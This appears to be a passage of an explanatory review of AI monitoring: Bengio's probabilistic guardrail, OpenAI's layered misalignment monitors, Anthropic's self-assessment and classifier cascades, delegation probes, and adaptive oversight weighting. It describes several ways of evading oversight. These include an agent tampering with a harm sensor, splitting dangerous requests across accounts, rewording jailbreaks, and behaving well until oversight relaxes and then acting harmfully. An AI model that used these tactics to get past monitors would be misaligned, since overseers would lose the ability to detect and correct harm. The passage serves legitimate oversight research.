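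This makes realizability much more believable but weakens the earlier bound, because the larger set needs a prior that strongly favours theories with short descriptions. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so almost any theory that the data had not practically ruled out could block an action by itself.

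Another obstacle is that nobody can calculate an exact posterior over so many theories. The plausible set is even harder to approximate than the posterior because it depends on improbable theories. In the three-theory example, five random draws from the posterior would miss the pessimistic theory 95% of the time, and 100 draws would still miss it 37% of the time. A small ensemble could miss it just as easily.

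Bengio proposes training neural networks to estimate posteriors and to search for cautious theories, so that most of the work happens before the guardrail is used. He expects these estimates to improve with more computation, which would make more powerful AI systems easier to guard. But a network that estimates risk can make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list correcting these mistakes as an open problem, and warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

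The guardrail also requires a definition of harm. The 2024 proposal allows any definition that makes harm a yes-or-no event, and suggests describing the event in ordinary language and spreading the posterior over possible interpretations. A vague description would then produce more cautious estimates, as long as the intended meaning was among the interpretations.

Records of harm can also mislead the guardrail. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the correct theory. If the agent disabled the sensor, the data would start to favour the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, both theories are likely to remain plausible until the sensor first fails. The guardrail can therefore reject the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if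 tampering counts as harm under the correct theory.

The same small α can make the guardrail reject useful actions, as it did in the simulation. A strange theory may fit all the data so far and still predict disaster from a harmless action. The theorems limit underestimates of risk but not overestimates. One suggestion is to let a trusted mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the system evidence against needlessly alarming theories. Bengio and colleagues do not test this or calculate how much useful activity their guardrail would block.

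### Many acceptable risks

Even a guardrail that correctly estimates the risk of every action can permit a large total risk. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. This explains why the cheating guardrail, which used the true risks, still allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1.

The 2024 theorem implies a limit on the total probability of harm over many actions. The probability δ that the estimates fail covers all actions together, but the permitted risk is added for each action. With n actions and a threshold of t, the probability of any harm is therefore at most δ + n × t. For δ = 5%, t = 0.001 and 25 actions, the bound is 7.5%. For 1,000 actions it exceeds 100% and is useless. Keeping the second term at 1% over 1,000 actions would require a threshold of 0.00001, and a cautious guardrail might then reject nearly every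 action.

The safety case has the same gap between single answers and the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues say that many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable total, and that the release rule does not prevent this. They therefore assume separately that the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, would keep the total within the limit. Anyone who deploys the system would have to verify this assumption for the specific harm and setting.

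Suppose each release raises the log odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, and the increases add up. After 1,000 releases, the odds are about 22,000 times as high, and a risk of one in a million has become 2.2%. The researchers suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases or tracking how much of it the system has used. Either method needs a proven relation between the risk of each release and the total risk, which the researchers leave to future work.

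Such a relation is hard to establish when answers are dangerous only in combination. A user could ask for a toxin recipe in ten parts, each harmless alone. The guardrail can take earlier questions into account if the program around the Predictor supplies them, and might then withhold the last few parts. If the user asks each question from a different account, the program may have no history to supply.

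## Layered monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic: deciding what to escalate

Checking every action against every plausible theory of the world would take far too much computation at the scale of a large AI company's traffic, even if someone knew how. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use layers of monitors. Monitors that need little computation check everything, and their scores determine which cases go on to more computationally intensive monitors and finally to people.

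### OpenAI's internal system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company looks for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by AI agents in its internal traffic. Layer 0 consists of activation probes. Layer 1 is a model that reviews cases, layer 2 is an agent that investigates them, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. Finally, human responders try to intervene before an incident gets worse.

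The layers presumably run in order of how much computation they use, since an agent that searches for further evidence uses far more than a probe. A layer needs only a cut-off on its score to pass a case upwards, so the system can work even if the scores are not probabilities.

To see what such a chain can achieve, suppose that agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and that the layers make errors independently.

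| Layer | Harmful actions passed on | Harmless actions passed on | Harmful left | Harmless left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 95% | 2% | 95 | 19,998 |
| Reviewer | 95% | 5% | 90 | 1,000 |
| Investigative agent | 95% | 10% | 86 | 100 |
| Automated investigation | 95% | 20% | 81 | 20 |

People then see about 100 cases, four fifths of them harmful, although no single layer is especially accurate. Another 19 harmful actions never reach a person.

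The result depends heavily on the layers making independent errors. If all four layers missed the same five harmful actions, 95 would reach people instead of 81, so shared misses would help. Shared false alarms would be much worse, because if every later layer also flagged the 19,998 harmless actions that the probes flag, all of them would reach the human responders.

Each layer also changes the base rate for the next. In the example, one in 10,000 of all actions is harmful, compared with about one in 210 of those that reach the reviewer. A reviewer whose scores were calibrated on random traffic would therefore understate the risk of the cases it sees, unless somebody corrected the scores for the new base rate.

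OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and runs red-team exercises, in which people try to get past the monitors. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed. OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they do. Training that penalised an agent for every alarm could teach it to avoid alarms rather than harm.

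### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has used a different kind of first layer since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

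This adds little computation because the model still has its intermediate results for the whole conversation in memory, whereas a separate guard would have to read the conversation from the beginning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation.

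On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones. If these rates held for real harm and one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 7% of the flags would be correct.

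However, the 78% measures agreement with another model. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones. Self-assessment could miss 22% of these 590, or about 130, which could in principle include all 90 harmful ones. The 94% figure makes this very unlikely, since the worst cases are probably easier to agree on. But when harm is rare, even a small false-alarm rate in the stronger classifier means that most of the conversations that both flag can be harmless.

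Larger models matched the reference more often. According to 凤凰网, the share flagged at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. The 96% is higher than the figure for Fable 5, so the two probably come from different tests. In another experiment, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. Detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or more. This suggests that the model learned to detect harm in general, not just the kinds listed in its training data.

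### What the priority score means

Claude learned how to assess conversations through examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude on six criteria, including a correct format, the right flag and category, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

The flag is therefore a label, and the priority score imitates another model's urgency rating. This training never compares the score with how often such conversations turn out to be harmful, so the score can rank cases for review but is not a probability of harm. It may also partly reflect how serious the harm would be, which helps with ranking but makes the score even less like a probability.

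Anthropic uses the assessments mainly after the event. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. This makes a 1% false-positive rate much less of a problem. If an organisation has 100 harmless conversations in a day and false flags occur independently, it has only a 0.3% chance of getting five or more flags. An organisation with ten harmful conversations has about a 99% chance of getting that many.

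Real errors are not independent. For example, a security company may have hundreds of legitimate conversations that all resemble attacks. Anthropic's system can take an approved purpose into account, such as research into flaws in a particular piece of open-source software, while still flagging attacks on other targets. An organisation with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, so the number of flags has to be compared with the amount of traffic.

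Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 reports that in one case they uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September they revealed a group using Claude to automate investment scams. These cases show that the flags are useful, but they involve repeated misuse, which grouping makes easy to find. Someone who asks one dangerous question from a new account leaves no such pattern.

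The design has two weaknesses. Claude is likely to share any blind spots of the model it learned from. A model that had learned to deceive users could also lie in its assessment, so the method is better suited to detecting misuse by people than misbehaviour by Claude.

### Blocking while the user waits

Self-assessment works poorly as a live filter. When the researchers used it to block attacks immediately, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which request was blocked and keep rewording it until one version gets through.

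Anthropic uses a separate cascade for live blocking, concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company arrived at it. The first version checked inputs and outputs separately and cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more compute. It also missed attacks that only made sense when the question and answer appeared together, such as one in which the model replaced the names of chemicals with "food flavorings".

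The company then trained a classifier to read both sides of the conversation. The classifier cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but needed 50% more computation. The final system therefore uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. It then combines the classifier's score with that of a probe. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they add computation but do not lead directly to refusals.

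In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to break it. The system adds about 1% to computation. Most refusals may still be mistakes. If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons help and the system catches every one, it would correctly refuse 10 queries in a million and wrongly refuse about 500. That many wrong refusals can be acceptable when missing a real attempt could lead to many deaths.

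When Anthropic sets the cut-off, it treats missing a harmful request as worse than refusing a safe one. For Claude Fable 5, it widened what it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it accepts more false positives as a result. The margin accounts for the difference between the two errors without using a probability, but it doesn't show how much risk the extra refusals remove.

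Google DeepMind's work on probes for cyberattacks led to much the same arrangement. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers, notes that Anthropic's probes read all the layers and classify whole exchanges, while Google's read one middle layer and classify only the input. Existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tested.

### When the order of cases is enough

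If an operator can review a fixed number of cases a day, lets the rest pass, and considers every missed harm equally bad, the operator needs only a good ranking of cases by risk. Calibrating the scores would not change which cases get reviewed.

This stops being true when the stakes differ. Suppose there is time to review one of these two cases:

| Case | Probability of harm | Loss if missed | Expected loss |
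|---|---|---|---|
| Possible spam campaign | 0.30 | 10 | 3 |
| Possible help with a pathogen | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |

Ranking by score puts the spam first, and ranking by expected loss puts the pathogen first. The second ranking depends on accurate probabilities. If the monitor overstates small risks and the true probability in the pathogen case is 0.002, the expected loss is 2 and the spam should come first. The scores are in the same order either way, so AUROC would not reveal the error.

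A ranking is also not enough when the operator can change the review budget, because it shows which cases to review next but not whether to stop. Suppose the operator has reviewed the 100 most suspicious cases and could review another 100 at a cost of 1 each, with a loss of 500 for each missed harm. If the next 100 cases have an average probability of harm of 0.004, reviewing them costs 100 and saves an expected 200. If the average is 0.0004, reviewing them still costs 100 but saves an expected 20.

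Probabilities also help when several monitors examine the same case. Take self-assessment, with its 78% detection and 1% false alarms, and an invented second monitor that catches 50% of harm with 0.1% false alarms. With a base rate of one in 1,000, and errors that are independent among both harmful and harmless cases, Bayes' rule gives the following results:

| Flags | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
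| Self-assessment only | 3.8% |
| Second monitor only | 10.0% |
| Both | 97.5% |

Counting flags would treat the first two cases alike, although one is more than twice as likely to be harmful as the other. The third figure would be far too high if both monitors responded to the same words.

Finally, a company may want to report how many harmful conversations go unflagged. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment leaves 98,923 unflagged, of which 22 are harmful. If the monitor's scores were calibrated probabilities, the company could estimate the number of harmful ones by adding up the scores of the unflagged conversations. But if the monitor never gives a score below 1%, that estimate would be at least 989.

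### Sending the right cases to a stronger model

McKenzie and colleagues' 2025 probes for high-stakes conversations were also an early test of a cascade. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested, although the probes used about a millionth of the compute. The probes caught many more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, so they were better suited to choosing cases for a second check than to deciding alone.

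McKenzie and colleagues sent the stronger model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's score with the model's. This worked better than either monitor alone with the same amount of computation. It helped even when the second model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

Looking for doubtful cases near the median made sense in this test because half the conversations were high-stakes, but it would work poorly in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, those in the middle of the ranking are nearly all plainly harmless, and the doubtful ones may be around the 99th percentile. Having the stronger model review the 10% closest to the median would then achieve almost nothing, so an operator would have to select conversations near the alarm threshold instead.

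Closeness to the median has another weakness, since a case can be doubtful for the probe and just as hard for the stronger model. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, tried to predict directly whether the stronger model, which they call the expert, would improve the result. For a case x with the correct label y, they define the delegation value as

v = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

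The quantity v is the probability the expert gives the correct label minus the probability the probe gives it. When v is positive, replacing the probe's score with the expert's moves the score toward the correct label. The correct label is unknown when a new case arrives, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict v from the model's activations.

Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, a practitioner gave a medical assistant the findings of a wrist scan, which the dataset labels low-stakes. The safety probe correctly scored it 0.051, but the expert scored it almost 1, so the delegation value was −0.95. The median rule would have sent this case to the expert and made the result worse. The new probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66 and did not escalate it. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The safety probe was confidently wrong, so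 the median rule ranked the case 100th of 128 for escalation. The new probe sent it to the expert, which classified it correctly.

The method also keeps the share of cases sent to the expert within a budget. It starts with the strictest cut-off and tests progressively looser ones on held-out cases, stopping at the first that might exceed the budget. With 500 held-out cases, a budget of 35% and 90% confidence, a cut-off passes only if it would send at most 160 cases, or 32%, to the expert. Among the cut-offs that pass, the system picks the one that performed best on a separate set of cases. It can therefore leave part of the budget unused when more calls to the expert would make the results worse.

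Pona and colleagues tested this on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, using the much larger Gemma-3-27B as the expert and probes on Llama-3.2-1B. With a budget of 35%, AUROC was 4.0 points higher than with the median rule, and accuracy was 2.8 points higher. Most of the improvement came from choosing better cases, since the new probe still gained 3.8 points of AUROC and 2.8 of accuracy when both methods had to send the same number of cases from each batch.

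Another experiment used an expert that was worse than the probe on average. Few cases benefited from being sent to this expert, and those were hard to identify, but the system could still find some. The median rule had to use its whole budget whether or not sending cases helped.

The guarantee covers the number of expert calls but not the amount of missed harm. Like the conformal guarantees on false alarms, it also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A sudden wave of attacks could push the number of calls over the budget just when they are most useful. A 35% budget is also large, amounting to 350,000 expert calls a day for a service with a million daily conversations.

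A second version guarantees performance and minimises the number of calls, but it may find no cut-off that meets the target. Accuracy is also a poor target when harm is rare, because a monitor that never raises an alarm can meet it.

An operator who considers a missed harm much worse than an unnecessary review could train the second probe to predict how much the expert would reduce the loss from the decision, rather than the delegation value itself. The size of the delegation value does not determine whether the expert's score would change the decision. If the expert raises a harmful case's score from 0.6 to 0.9, the delegation value is 0.3, but any sensible threshold would send the case to review either way. Raising the score from 0.001 to 0.003 gives a delegation value of only 0.002, but it would trigger a review if the operator treats a missed harm as 500 times as bad as a review, which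 puts the threshold at 0.002.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

An agent's action can be risky in ways that different monitors notice separately. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine several monitors, or overseers, to choose among the actions an agent proposes. One of the options is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person. For each action a, they add up how far the overseers' scores qᵢ differ from their scores for the baseline a₀:

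penalty(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system then picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ × penalty(a), where U is the agent's own rating of the action and λ sets how much the overseers count. Here is an invented choice for an agent that edits code:

| Action | Agent's rating | Penalty | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the login system | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 | −14 |
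| Fix one function | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Change nothing (baseline) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The system rewrites everything at λ = 0, makes the small fix at λ = 2 and leaves the code alone at λ = 6.

These scores do not have to be probabilities, but their scale matters. An overseer that scores from 0 to 100 can outweigh dozens that score from 0 to 1, and changing λ does not correct this. The penalty also counts differences in both directions, so an overseer that scores an action as safer than the baseline makes the system less likely to choose it.

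After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. This resembles rolling risk control, except that it adjusts a choice between actions instead of an alarm threshold. The underlying conformal decision theory guarantees that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations. This guarantee holds only if a high enough λ reliably prevents harm.

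The reason is visible when one adds up the adjustments over T actions:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

If λ starts at 0, the system always chooses a harmless baseline once λ reaches 5, and η is 0.1, then λ cannot rise much above 5 and the last term is at most about 51/T. With a target of 5%, the upper limit on the average loss is 56% after 100 actions, 10.1% after 1,000 and 5.5% after 10,000. A larger step size η tightens this limit sooner but makes the agent's behaviour swing more sharply between bold and cautious.

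Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which players can gain by acting unethically, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both tests, the violation rates closely matched the targets.

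That match is weak evidence that the overseers were useful, because the update keeps the long-run rate from exceeding the target even when overseers give random scores, as long as a high λ makes the agent fall back on the baseline. The preserved reward is better evidence, since poor overseers would make the agent use the baseline more often and earn less reward.

The guarantee covers only the losses the system detects. If it detects half of all harmful actions, a recorded rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. A hidden flaw in code may not cause visible damage for months, and until then the system would count the action as safe and become less cautious.

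A long harmless period has the same effect. With the numbers above, each harmless action lowers λ by 0.005, so 1,000 of them would take it from 5 to 0, where the overseers have no influence. An agent with harmful aims could behave well for that long and then choose its most damaging action. The average loss would still be far below 5%, because a single action adds at most 1 to the total loss, however much damage it does.
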